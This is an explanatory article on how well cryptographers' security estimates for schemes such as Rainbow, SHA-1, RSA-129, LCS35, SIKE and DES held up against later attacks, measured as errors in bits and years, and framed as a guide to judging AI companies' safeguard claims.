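# How long expert security estimates hold against determined attackers, in cryptography and in AI

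## What a security margin claims and how to score it

A security estimate is a statement of how much effort an attacker would need to defeat a protection. Cryptographers, who design and attack methods for keeping digital messages secret and authentic, have published numerical estimates since the 1970s. Other researchers then spent years trying to break the same methods, so many of the estimates have been tested. Companies that build AI models now make comparable claims about what their models cannot do and about their safeguards, meaning any measures to stop a model from giving harmful help or being misused. The record of the cryptographers' estimates is some evidence of how far to trust the AI companies' claims, though the barriers in cryptography and AI differ in important ways.

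Rainbow is a digital signature scheme that Ding and Schmidt proposed in 2005. By 2022 it was one of three signature finalists in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contest to find cryptography that resists quantum computers. NIST required every entry to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard encryption method. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, quotes the call for entries, which set that minimum at 2^143 logic operations, or gates. Then Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, recovered the secret key of Rainbow's smallest version, in the form its designers had submitted to the second round, with an attack that takes 53 hours on average. The attacker guesses a random vector and tries to solve a system of equations based on it, which takes a laptop three and a half hours. For about one guess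 in 15, the solution is a piece of the secret key. Beullens estimated that the whole attack takes about 2^61 gates, compared with an estimated 2^123 for the best earlier attack.

### Keys, signatures and hash functions

An encryption key is a string of bits that controls how an algorithm scrambles a message. Someone who holds the right key can reverse the scrambling, but an attacker without it should have no faster method than trying keys one after another. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values.

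A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Messaging apps, browsers and online shops depend on this. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* lists impersonation on WhatsApp, fake web pages and malicious software updates as consequences of forgery.

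A hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Signature algorithms usually sign the digest instead of the message, so if a forger can make two documents with the same digest (a collision), a signature on one is valid for the other. Because each new digest can match any earlier one, finding a collision for an n-bit digest takes only about 2^(n/2) tries. SHA-1, a hash function that NIST standardized in 1995, has a 160-bit digest, so the claim is that finding a collision takes about 2^80 tries.

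### From work to time

The work factor of a scheme is the amount of computation that the best known attack on it needs, and its bits of security are the base-2 logarithm of that amount. In NIST's glossary, S bits of security means that an attacker should need roughly 2^S basic operations, so losing one bit halves the work. Theorists use a stricter definition, under which a scheme has b bits of security if no attack, known or unknown, succeeds with high probability in time 2^b or less (Bernstein and Lange, 2013, *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*). Nobody can calculate the work needed for an undiscovered attack, so a figure based on known attacks is only an upper bound on true strength, as *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) points out, and new attacks can only lower the figure.

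To turn work into time, one needs to know what the attacker can buy:

time to break = work needed ÷ (operations per second per dollar × dollars spent)

Romailler (2025), in *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision*, estimated the cost of a collision using a gaming graphics card that costs $1,999 and computes about 68 billion SHA-1 digests a second, or 34 million operations per second per dollar. The attack in Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* needs about 2^61.6 operations on consumer cards. With $4,000 of hardware, the formula gives just under 300 days. Romailler calculates 296 days for two cards, plus $1,470 for electricity.

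Now suppose that the designers of some scheme claim 2^80 operations, and that the attacker can do 2^60 a year. The security margin, the gap between the work the best known attack needs and the work the attacker can afford, is 20 bits. The break takes 2^20 years, about a million. Three changes are enough to use that up:

| Change | Work needed | Operations a year | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
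| Original claim | 2^80 | 2^60 | about 1,000,000 years |
| A better algorithm removes 11 bits | 2^69 | 2^60 | 512 years |
| Machines do 16 times as much per dollar | 2^69 | 2^64 | 32 years |
| The budget grows 32-fold | 2^69 | 2^69 | 1 year |

These figures are realistic. In 2005, cryptanalysts cut SHA-1's security by 11 bits in a single step. An attacker limited to 2^60 operations a year has little computing power, since one of Romailler's graphics cards does nearly twice that. By contrast, the Bitcoin network was computing more than 800 billion billion digests a second in early 2025, a rate that would complete 2^80 operations in about 25 minutes. Its chips compute a different hash function, so they can't simply be used to attack SHA-1.

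### Four ways an estimate fails

Faster hardware is the easiest cause of failure to foresee. By Romailler's figures, a SHA-1 collision took about eight years on one graphics card in 2020 and 1.6 years in 2025 using the same attack, a loss of 2.3 bits of security in five years.

Algorithmic improvements come in irregular jumps. Leurent and Peyrin cut the SHA-1 attack by 3.5 bits, from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 operations on the same card. Beullens took 62 bits off Rainbow in one paper, a reduction that would have taken more than a century of hardware improvement at the rate Romailler gives. Even an improvement that looks like a trend may not be one. Between 2008 and 2016, researchers cut the computation needed for lattice sieving, the core of the best attacks on several leading post-quantum schemes, by 78 bits for one fixed problem size. Gupta and Rana calculate the average as 9.79 bits a year but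 sensibly decline to extrapolate it, since the next nine years brought no further reduction. They also compiled a 25-year chronology of breaks, in which every failure came from a previously unknown attack and none from a known attack becoming easier to run. This is partly because the chronology records sudden breaks, while a separate measure covers slow erosion.

An estimate can also assume too small an attacker. With the same algorithm and in the same year, the time needed to find a SHA-1 collision depends on the attacker's hardware. Two graphics cards at home need 296 days. Romailler found 22 servers for rent, each with eight slightly older cards, that could finish in under five days for less than $12,000. El Capitan, a supercomputer that cost an estimated $600 million, would take roughly an hour.

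A bypass avoids the protected part of a system, so the work factor doesn't apply. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) uses the comparison of a safe, which can't keep out a burglar who has the combination, however strong it is. Software may leak information about a key, or an employee may mishandle it. Milder lapses lower the security level without making it irrelevant. For example, a 256-bit key stored under 128-bit encryption has only 128 bits of security. The error from a bypass can't be meaningfully measured in bits, and averaging it with other errors would hide it, so bypasses need to be counted separately.

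### Theoretical and demonstrated breaks

A theoretical break is a published attack that needs less computation than the designers claimed, but still too much to carry out. A demonstrated break is an attack that someone has carried out on the real scheme at its proposed size. SHA-1 had a theoretical break in 2005 and a demonstrated one in 2017. The 2005 attack, which nobody ran, needed about 2^69 operations, some 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that a generic attack needs. The security writer Bruce Schneier called it "just on the far edge of feasibility with current technology" (quoted in TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA-1 collision attack*, 2017). In 2017 Google and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, produced a collision with an improved attack. SecurityWeek puts the work at 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, or about 6,500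 years on a single processor plus 100 years on a single graphics card.

SHA-1 therefore lasted ten years by one rule and 22 by the other. NIST followed neither rule exactly. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and forbade its use in digital signatures at the end of 2013, a little over three years before anyone demonstrated a collision.

If only demonstrated breaks count, a scheme isn't scored as broken until someone publicly carries out an attack, and another attacker may have already done so in secret. Counting theoretical breaks avoids that delay but relies on estimates of the computation an attack needs, which can be very loose. The designers of Kyber-512, an entry in the same contest as Rainbow, estimated that the best attack needs 2^151 gates but said the true figure might be up to 2^16 times higher or lower, a range that extends both above and below the floor of 2^143. Bernstein calls a scheme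 broken only when the published attacks clearly put it below the floor, and counts every doubtful case as safe. He warns that the actual failure rate could be much higher than the one this rule produces.

Beullens carried out his attack on the smallest second-round version of Rainbow on a laptop. For the slightly larger version in the final round, he only estimates that the attack would take 2^8 times more effort, or about nineteen months on the same laptop. Few people would defend that version on the ground that nobody had yet run the attack on it.

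### Error in bits and error in years

The error in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the claimed work to the work the break needed. A positive error means the claim was too high. For Rainbow, the error is 143 − 61, or 82 bits, if the claim is NIST's floor, which entries had to meet. Starting from the best earlier attack gives 62 bits, but that measures how much Beullens improved on earlier attacks. For SHA-1, the error was 11 bits in 2005, about 17 in 2017 and about 19 after Leurent and Peyrin. Each error needs a date because it can only grow as attacks improve.

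The error in years is the date until which a scheme was supposed to hold, minus the date it broke. Its sign can depend on which event counts as the break. A hypothetical 1995 forecast that SHA-1 would last twenty years would be ten years too optimistic if the theoretical break of 2005 counts, but two years too cautious if only the collision of 2017 does.

Both numbers in the subtraction must also be in the same unit, which is hard to ensure. Bernstein points out that NIST's draft rules in August 2016 rated the search for a collision in a 256-bit hash function at 128 bits, while the final rules in December rated it at 2^146 gates, though nothing about the hash functions had changed. The treatment of memory can change an estimate even more. ML-KEM-768, one of the standards that came out of the contest, is supposed to match AES-192. Gupta and Rana put it at 186 bits ignoring the attacker's memory,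 six short of the target, and at 318 when time is multiplied by memory. Bernstein and Lange give strong evidence that there are attacks on AES-128 that would run in well under 2^128 steps, but that finding and using one would take far more computation than trying the keys. The discrepancy arises because the usual definition of security leaves out the work of finding the attack. NIST now acknowledges that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have put the use of a single number in question. An error of five or ten bits may thus come only from how the attack was measured, but Rainbow's 82-bit error is too large to explain that way.

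### Why an unbroken scheme is not a correct claim

A scheme that nobody has broken yet has an unknown lifetime. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive. Scoring the scheme's security claim as correct would be a mistake, as the history of both schemes above shows. In 2003 SHA-1 had gone eight years unbroken. Rainbow looked even safer, but partly because few people were trying to break it. Beullens writes that attacks on it seemed to have stabilized after 2008, until its entry in the NIST contest brought cryptanalysts back.

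A survival curve tracks the share of a group still unbroken at each age, using both broken and unbroken schemes. Leaving out the unbroken ones would produce a sample of only failures. In Gupta and Rana's chronology, 10 of 22 generations of schemes broke, at ages between 6 and 22 years, and the other 12 are censored, meaning they had not broken when last observed.

A security claim with an end date can eventually be scored as correct. If a designer says that a scheme will withstand a certain attacker until 2030, and 2030 passes with no break, the claim has held, at least as far as the public record shows. Cryptanalysts can refute a claim of 2^128 security that has no end date, but time alone cannot confirm it.

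### What a claim has to state

A claim is scorable if it names an attacker, a budget, a date and what would count as failure. Bernstein and Lange give an example that nearly meets this standard. They say an attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 blocks of message data should not be able to break AES-CBC-MAC, a method of authenticating messages, with probability above 2^-20, about one in a million. A better attack would refute this claim. They contrast it with published conjectures that no result could contradict because their constants are unspecified. Their example still lacks a date, so it covers all future cryptanalysis as well as present knowledge. Prize challenges such as RSA-129, a 129-digit number for the public to factor, define failure in advance, because a correct answer is easy to check.

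A forecast can be hard to score if it leaves out even one condition. Leurent and Peyrin predicted that by 2025 it would cost less than $10,000 to produce a chosen-prefix collision in SHA-1, a more dangerous kind in which the forger picks how both documents begin. When Romailler checked, two graphics cards and the electricity came to about $9,100, so the forecast seems to have held. But the job needs 5.6 years of work from one card, or nearly three years from two (Romailler writes 413 days, which does not fit his other figures), and renting enough machines to finish sooner would have cost more than $10,000. Whether the forecast held therefore depends on how long the attacker was prepared to wait, which it did not specify.

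## Prize challenges with a published estimate

Public challenges leave less room for dispute than most security claims because the puzzle, its date and often an estimate of how long it will last are on record. People have solved four well-known challenges dating from 1976 to 2021, and the estimates behind them failed in different ways. One puzzle required exactly as much work as its designer estimated, but it lasted only 20 years instead of the intended 35.

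### RSA-129

In August 1977 Martin Gardner devoted his *Scientific American* column to a new encryption method by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT, named RSA after their initials. The recipient picks two large secret primes and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but the only known way to decrypt the message is to use the primes, which an attacker could find by factoring the product. Gardner printed a 129-digit product and a message encrypted with it, and offered $100 to the first person to decode the message.

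The estimate came from Rivest, who wrote to Gardner that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years (4×10^16) on a machine that could do a modular multiplication in a nanosecond. This operation multiplies two numbers, here of 125 digits each, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. No computer of 1977 came near that speed, although Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* describes the estimate as the time needed "with the technology of the day". In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who eventually decoded the message, rated Rivest's imaginary machine at about 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and a workstation of their own day at 35 MIPS.

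Rivest could not remember how he had arrived at 40 quadrillion years, so Atkins and colleagues tried to reconstruct the estimate. At a billion multiplications a second, 1.3×10^33 multiplications can be done in that time. The fastest factoring method with a published analysis in 1977 was probably Pollard's rho method, which needs about 4√p multiplications to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit prime, that is at most 1.3×10^32. The two numbers differ only by a factor of ten, which suggests that Rivest used this method and miscounted the zeros. The correct estimate would then have been 4 quadrillion years.

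His letter also set the prize to expire on April 1, 1982. Gardner left the date out of the column, and by 1994 everyone involved had forgotten it. Nobody had decoded the message by that date, so Rivest would have been right if he had claimed only that it would stay secret until then.

The team factored the number with the quadratic sieve. This method looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For 91, the numbers 10 and 3 work because 100 − 9 = 91, and the factors are 10 − 3 = 7 and 10 + 3 = 13. Nobody can find such a pair directly for a 129-digit number, so the solvers collect millions of relations, each recording a square whose remainder splits almost entirely into small primes. A matrix calculation then finds a set of relations whose product is a square on both sides.

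Many computers can share the collecting. From August 1993, about 600 volunteers ran the program on more than 1,600 machines, mostly overnight and at weekends, and emailed in the results. By March 26, 1994, after just under 220 days, the team had 8.4 million relations. The matrix step took 45 hours on a parallel computer. On April 2, the fourth candidate pair of squares gave the two primes, and the decrypted message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". The winners gave the $100 prize to the Free Software Foundation.

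They put the total effort at 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is the output of a computer that executes a million instructions a second for a year, or about 3×10^13 instructions, according to Schneier (1995), in *Factoring*. To compare this with Rivest's claim, both have to be in instructions. A machine that does a billion modular multiplications a second and rates at 3 million MIPS spends about 3,000 instructions on each, so:

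claimed work: 1.3×10^33 multiplications × 3,000 ≈ 2^121.5 instructions

work done: 5,000 MIPS-years × 3×10^13 ≈ 2^57 instructions

error: about 64 bits

Counting each multiplication as a single instruction, without the conversion, would give 53 bits. Rivest's figure was for 125 digits, so the error for the slightly longer number in the column is about one bit larger.

Faster hardware explains none of this error, because Rivest had fixed the machine's speed in advance and set it extremely generously. Atkins and colleagues calculated that with the elliptic curve method, a factoring algorithm invented after 1977, his machine would have a fair chance of finding the smaller prime in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate, a difference of 58 bits when both are counted in modular multiplications. They credit the whole difference to better factoring methods, though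 if Rivest did miscount, about three of those bits come from his mistake. They thought the same machine might need less than a day with the quadratic sieve.

### The estimate in the inventors' own paper

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a far better estimate within months. Their own paper on RSA appeared in 1978, and it gives the cost of the fastest factoring algorithm they knew of, a method that Richard Schroeppel had devised but not published. For a number n, the number of operations is approximately

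exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

where ln is the natural logarithm. They tabulated the result for six sizes from 50 to 500 digits, with each operation taking a microsecond. All six rows follow correctly from the formula. Here are four of them, with RSA-129 worked out in the same way:

| Digits | Operations | Time at one microsecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4×10^10 | 3.9 hours |
| 75 | 9.0×10^12 | 104 days |
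| 100 | 2.3×10^15 | 74 years |
| 129 (RSA-129) | 6.1×10^17 | 19,000 years |
| 200 | 1.2×10^23 | 3.8 billion years |

(Rounding the number up to 10^129, as the inventors did in their table, gives 7×10^17 operations.) If an operation is one instruction, a machine that does one operation every microsecond runs at 1 MIPS, and the formula gives 19,000 MIPS-years. The volunteers spent about 5,000, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about four, or two bits.

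Rivest's two estimates, made at nearly the same time, differ by about 62 bits. Most of the difference comes from the choice of algorithm. With Pollard's method, the work grows tenfold for every two digits added to the smaller prime, whereas with Schroeppel's it grows much more slowly. Anyone who judges cryptographers by the estimate of 40 quadrillion years is using a figure that Rivest had improved on by 1978, 16 years before the factorization, though it was the figure that Gardner's readers saw. Shamir recalled that the inventors felt confident that "with such a huge modulus the message will never be recovered", even though their own formula gave 19,000 years on one slow machine and they recommended 200 digits for real use.

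The two-bit error was also partly luck. Atkins and colleagues point out that the exact formula contains an unknown correction term and say that ignoring it "hardly makes sense". The inventors also left out the matrix step, which they thought trivial. Including it, with the best matrix methods of 1978, multiplies the exponent by 1.4, which for RSA-129 would mean about 7×10^24 operations and an error of roughly 25 bits. Later work on matrices consisting mostly of zeros brought the exponent back down to the one in the paper. If an "operation" meant arithmetic on long numbers rather than a single instruction, the original error was several bits larger than two.

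The same formula is much more dependable for scaling up from a recent measurement. Researchers started from a 116-digit number that had taken 400 MIPS-years and predicted 950 MIPS-years for a 120-digit number, which took 825. Scaling from that result to RSA-129 gives 4,200, which is within the range of what the team spent. These extrapolations cover 4 and 9 digits using one known algorithm, so they involve little of the uncertainty that Rivest faced in 1977.

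### The 35-year time capsule

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by filling a time capsule, which it would open when someone solved a puzzle set by Rivest. He designed the puzzle, called LCS35, to take another 35 years. A solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a published number n, and repeats this with the remainder about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Rivest could take a shortcut because he knew the two primes whose product is n. He explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he sees no way for a solver without those primes to avoid doing all the squarings.

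Ron Rivest set his LCS35 puzzle at about 80 trillion squarings, based on a forecast of computer speeds. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion a year, and would need about 850 years to solve the puzzle. But he assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, 65-fold in all. A solver who started in 1999 and bought a new machine every year would then complete between 70 and 77 trillion squarings in 35 years, close to the number required.

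*LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on April 15, 2019, after three years and three months of computation. He used an ordinary Intel desktop processor and a free software library for arithmetic on very long numbers. A day after he sent in his solution, a group called Cryptophage wrote that it was also close to one. The group finished on May 10, after only two months. Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University had designed a new squaring algorithm for the group, which ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular task.

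Rivest's estimate has an error of zero bits when measured as work. As he said in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but each squaring had become much faster than he predicted. Fabrot's computer averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, while the forecast implies 53,000 for early 2016, around the time he started. That is an error of four bits in speed. The Cryptophage chip managed about 15 million a second against an implied 66,000, an error of eight bits. Some of the gap may come from the forecast's starting speed of 3,000 squarings a second, which was for a Java program, and faster software probably existed at the time.

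Rivest says the estimate was "within a factor of two", and it was, since the puzzle lasted 20 years against a predicted 35. But that comparison flatters the estimate, because there may have been no serious attempt for most of those 20 years. By his own forecast, someone who began in 2016 would have needed about 21 years, including upgrades, but Fabrot needed a little over three. Neither Rivest nor outside observers knew that anyone was working on the puzzle. In ScienceBlogs' *Top 50 cryptogram solved* (2019), the author recalls predicting in 2017 that nobody would solve it before 2033. At the time of that prediction, Fabrot's computer had been running for at least a year.

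### Merkle's two bets

Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, bet his own money that his designs were secure and lost twice. His scheme relied on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Mathematicians believe that no fast method solves every case, but some lists are easy. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives the example 171, 197, 459, 1191, 2410, where each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. If the total is 3798, the chosen numbers must include 2410, because the other four add up to only 2018. That leaves 1388, which must include 1191, and the remaining 197 is in the list.

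The recipient keeps this easy list secret and disguises it by multiplying every number by 2550 and taking the remainder after dividing by 8443. The result, 5457, 4213, 5316, 6013, 7439, has no obvious pattern, and the recipient can publish it. To send the five bits 01011, the sender transmits the sum of the second, fourth and fifth published numbers, 17,665. The recipient reverses the multiplication, gets 3798, and solves the easy problem above. A real key would have a hundred numbers or more.

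Merkle offered $100 in 1976 to anyone who could break the scheme. Shamir broke it in the spring of 1982. He used the published list to calculate a multiplier and a divisor that turn the list back into an easy one. These need not be the pair the recipient used. Merkle paid and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the attack was "undeniably a great breakthrough". That August, at the Crypto '82 conference, Adleman demonstrated another attack on knapsacks on an Apple II home computer.

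Merkle then offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that repeats the disguise several times with different multipliers. Ernie Brickell claimed the money in the summer of 1984, with an attack that broke a system of 40 repetitions and 100 numbers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. Diffie had thought in 1982 that the press was too quick to call knapsack systems dead, but he admitted defeat in the autumn of 1984.

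Merkle gave no work factor for either version, so the error in his estimate cannot be computed in bits. He also set no end date, so he could lose the bets but had no way to win them. The bets are better evidence of designers' confidence than of their accuracy. Merkle knew the scheme as well as anyone and had just seen one version of it fail, and he then raised the stake tenfold. The difficulty of the general knapsack problem had not protected the scheme, because an attacker only had to solve the special cases that the disguise produced.

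### The SIKE prize

SIKE, like Rainbow, was one of the 69 schemes in the first round of the NIST contest. In June 2021 Microsoft offered prizes for breaking two deliberately small versions, $5,000 for the one with a 182-bit prime and $50,000 for the one with a 217-bit prime. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize that August, according to Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021). Their break did not cast doubt on the versions meant for real use, the smallest of which had a 434-bit prime. The best general attack then known took about the fourth root of the prime in steps, which is 2^46 for the 182-bit prime and more than 2^108 for the 434-bit prime.

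On July 5, 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round. On July 22 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven claimed the $50,000, and about a week later they published an attack that broke every proposed size. Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on the contest's public mailing list, passed on their run times, all on one processor core:

| Version | Time to break |
|---|---|
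| 182-bit challenge | 4 minutes |
| 217-bit challenge | 6 minutes |
| SIKEp434, lowest security level | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751, highest security level | 20 hours 37 minutes |

SIKE builds on SIDH, a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011 for two people to agree on a secret key. Each person chooses a secret map from a public starting curve to a second curve, and publishes the second curve. Each also publishes where the map sends two particular points, so that both can compute the same key. Castryck and Decru's program uses these extra points to recover one person's secret. It guesses the first few digits, combines two curves into a larger object according to the guess, and follows a chain of maps from there. If the guess is right, the object at the end splits into two curves, which almost never happens if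 the guess is wrong. The program can therefore confirm the secret a few digits at a time rather than all at once. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) traces the test to a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997, and notes that the extra points had always been a worry.

The 62-minute attack on SIKEp434 took about 2^43 cycles, assuming a core that runs 3 billion cycles a second. The earlier attack needed 2^108 steps, so the error is at least 65 bits, and probably much more because each step takes many cycles. The comparison with NIST's minimum of 2^143 gates is rougher. Beullens estimated that his 53-hour attack on Rainbow took 2^61 gates. At the same rate, a 62-minute attack takes about 2^55 gates, which makes the error about 88 bits.

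For the 217-bit challenge, the same calculation gives a minimum error of only 14 bits. The old attack's running time grows exponentially with the size of the prime and the new one's does not, so the gap widens as the prime gets larger. Microsoft's small challenges gave hardly any early warning, because the attack used to win the larger prize also broke the full-size scheme within a day. Small challenges can give early warning when attackers improve gradually.

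Jao, one of SIDH's inventors, called the result legitimate and very impressive. He mentioned a random starting curve as a possible repair, but warned that it might not hold. Eleven days later another contributor to the thread reported a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too. Much the same had happened with knapsacks in 1982, when Gustavus Simmons first thought that a more careful choice of multiplier would defeat Shamir's attack, but soon learned that the attack extended to a far larger class of knapsacks.

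### The results side by side

| Claim | Predicted lifetime | Actual lifetime | Error in bits | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129, Rivest's letter (1977) | 40 quadrillion years on a very fast machine | 17 years | 64 | Slow algorithm assumed, possible miscount |
| RSA-129, formula in the inventors' paper (1978) | 19,000 years on one slow machine | 16 years | About 2 | 1,600 machines shared the work |
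| LCS35 (1999) | 35 years | 20 years | 0 in work, 4 to 8 in speed | Squaring became cheaper than forecast |
| Knapsack, one disguise (1976) | None stated | 6 years | No claim to compare | New attack |
| Knapsack, repeated disguise (1982) | None stated | 2 years | No claim to compare | New attack |
| SIKEp434, based on SIDH (2011) | None stated | 11 years | At least 65 | New attack using a theorem from 1997 |

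The estimates for Rivest's letter and SIKE had large errors because each assumed an attack that a much better one later replaced. For LCS35 and the 1978 formula, the solvers used essentially the method the designer had assumed, and the error was eight bits or less. A designer can't know in advance whether a much better attack will be found.

### What challenges can't show

These cases are famous partly because the designers lost, so the table above cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. That would require data on every challenge anyone has set, including the many that nobody writes about because nothing happened.

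An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence of strength, because the prizes are tiny. Martin Hellman, who worked with Diffie and Merkle, recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that colleagues thought him crazy to enter a field where the US National Security Agency had had "a megabudget for decades". An agency like that has no reason to reveal a secret method for $100 or even $50,000. Schneier assumed in 1995 that a large government could use a billion MIPS-years, 200,000 times what RSA-129 took (a difference of almost 18 bits). By the same post's estimate, the RSA-129 volunteers had used about 0.03% of the internet's computing power. The size of a prize is also a poor guide to how hard the public is trying, since 600 people worked on RSA-129 for a share of $100 while LCS35 was neglected for years.

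Some challenges remain unsolved. RSA Laboratories, a security company, ran a factoring contest with prizes of up to $200,000 until 2007. A team factored the contest's 768-bit number too late to collect the $50,000 prize, and judged a 1,024-bit number to be about 1,000 times (ten bits) harder, according to Scientific American. The contest's 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit numbers, which no longer carry prizes, had no published factorization as of early 2025. The 131-bit problems set by Certicom, a company that specialized in elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer alternative to RSA, were also unsolved. All of these are censored observations, meaning that the eventual time to solution is unknown.

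Rivest has also set a successor to LCS35. It requires 2^56 squarings, 900 times as many as LCS35, with a number n that is 50% longer, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) estimates that it will last at least 15 years. To solve it sooner, someone who started immediately would have to average more than 150 million squarings a second, ten times the rate of the Cryptophage chip. This time Rivest has also invited solutions to shorter versions, starting at 2^28 squarings and doubling at each step. The submissions will show how fast the best machines have become.

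## Forecasts of how long keys and hash functions would last

Anyone who chooses a key length has to estimate how many years the key will stay secure, which can't be worked out from the work factor alone. Since the 1970s cryptographers have made such estimates by extrapolating the price of computing and, for some problems, the improvement of algorithms. Several of their forecasts predicted breaks at least five years too early. The serious overestimates of security came from claims that assumed no one would find a better algorithm, such as the original security claims for the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1.

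### The price of a DES key

In March 1975 the US government proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method for encrypting its unclassified data. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Whitfield Diffie first estimated that a $650 million machine could try them all in a week. After he and Martin Hellman worked on the idea together, the estimate fell to a machine that would cost $20 million and take a day, as Diffie recalls in *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998).

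Diffie and Hellman's design, published in 1977, had a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. The machine would try every key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average. Each chip searches its own share of the keys independently, so doubling the number of chips halves the time. They estimated the cost at $5,000 per key found, counting only a share of the machine's price, and feared that it would fall to about $50 within ten years.

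The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which was responsible for DES and is now NIST, had already held a workshop on such machines in August 1976. According to Meissner's *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976), the participants concluded that a machine that could search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. Their detailed estimate was $72 million, with a 10% to 20% chance of success. But they also described a slower machine that would cost $13.5 million and be ready in 1982, with a 60% chance of success. It would search all the keys in three months, and so find a key every six weeks on average. The executive summary leaves out this slower machine, which makes DES look safer than the workshop's figures did.

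The National Bureau of Standards (NBS) reported that one participant at a second workshop put the cost of a machine that could find a DES key in a day at $200 million and thought nobody would ever build it. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that the overwhelming majority of scientists they consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. Hellman predicted the opposite in *DES will be totally insecure within ten years* (1979). Dennis Branstad of NBS replied in the same magazine with *Hellman's data does not support his conclusion* (1979).

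Later designs were much cheaper. Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, described a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated that $10 million of custom chips would find one in six minutes.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, ended the argument by building a machine to crack DES. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the budget at about $210,000, including $80,000 for design and testing. About 1,500 custom chips together tested some 90 billion keys a second. The machine won an RSA Laboratories contest in 56 hours, after searching a quarter of the keys. Its designers expected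 a search to take 4.5 days on average.

Dividing each machine's speed by its price makes the estimates comparable:

| Machine | Price | Average time per key | Keys per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | 10 hours | 50,000 |
| NBS workshop's estimate for 1990 | $72 million | 10 hours | 14,000 |
| Wiener's design, presented in 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 2.9 million |
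| Blaze and colleagues' custom chips, 1996 | $10 million | 6 minutes | 10 million |
| EFF's machine, built in 1998 | $210,000 | 4.5 days | 440,000 |

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the usual form of Moore's law, Wiener's design implies that the workshop's one-day machine would have cost about $1.4 million in 1990. The official estimate of $72 million was therefore about 50 times too high, or nearly six bits. Diffie and Hellman seem to have estimated too low. By the same calculation, their machine would have cost about $570 million in 1977, although over 16 years the result depends heavily on the rate. If power per dollar doubles every two years, the price is about $90 million.

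The two earlier paper designs would have tested about 6 and 23 times as many keys per dollar as EFF's machine did. EFF's machine was a small prototype with some defective chips, but Kleinjung, Lenstra and colleagues (2012), in *Using the Cloud to Determine Key Strengths*, remark that special-purpose designs in general "are always harder to get to work and use than expected". A cost estimate for an unbuilt machine may therefore be several bits too low.

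In the late 1990s, US officials were still overestimating how long keys would last. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to decrypt one message. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, replied "64 bits, 7,000 years". At EFF's price, $3 million of custom chips would find a 64-bit key in about 81 days, so Crowell's estimate was too high by a factor of about 30,000, or 15 bits. It may have been correct for a Cray, which is poorly suited to trying keys.

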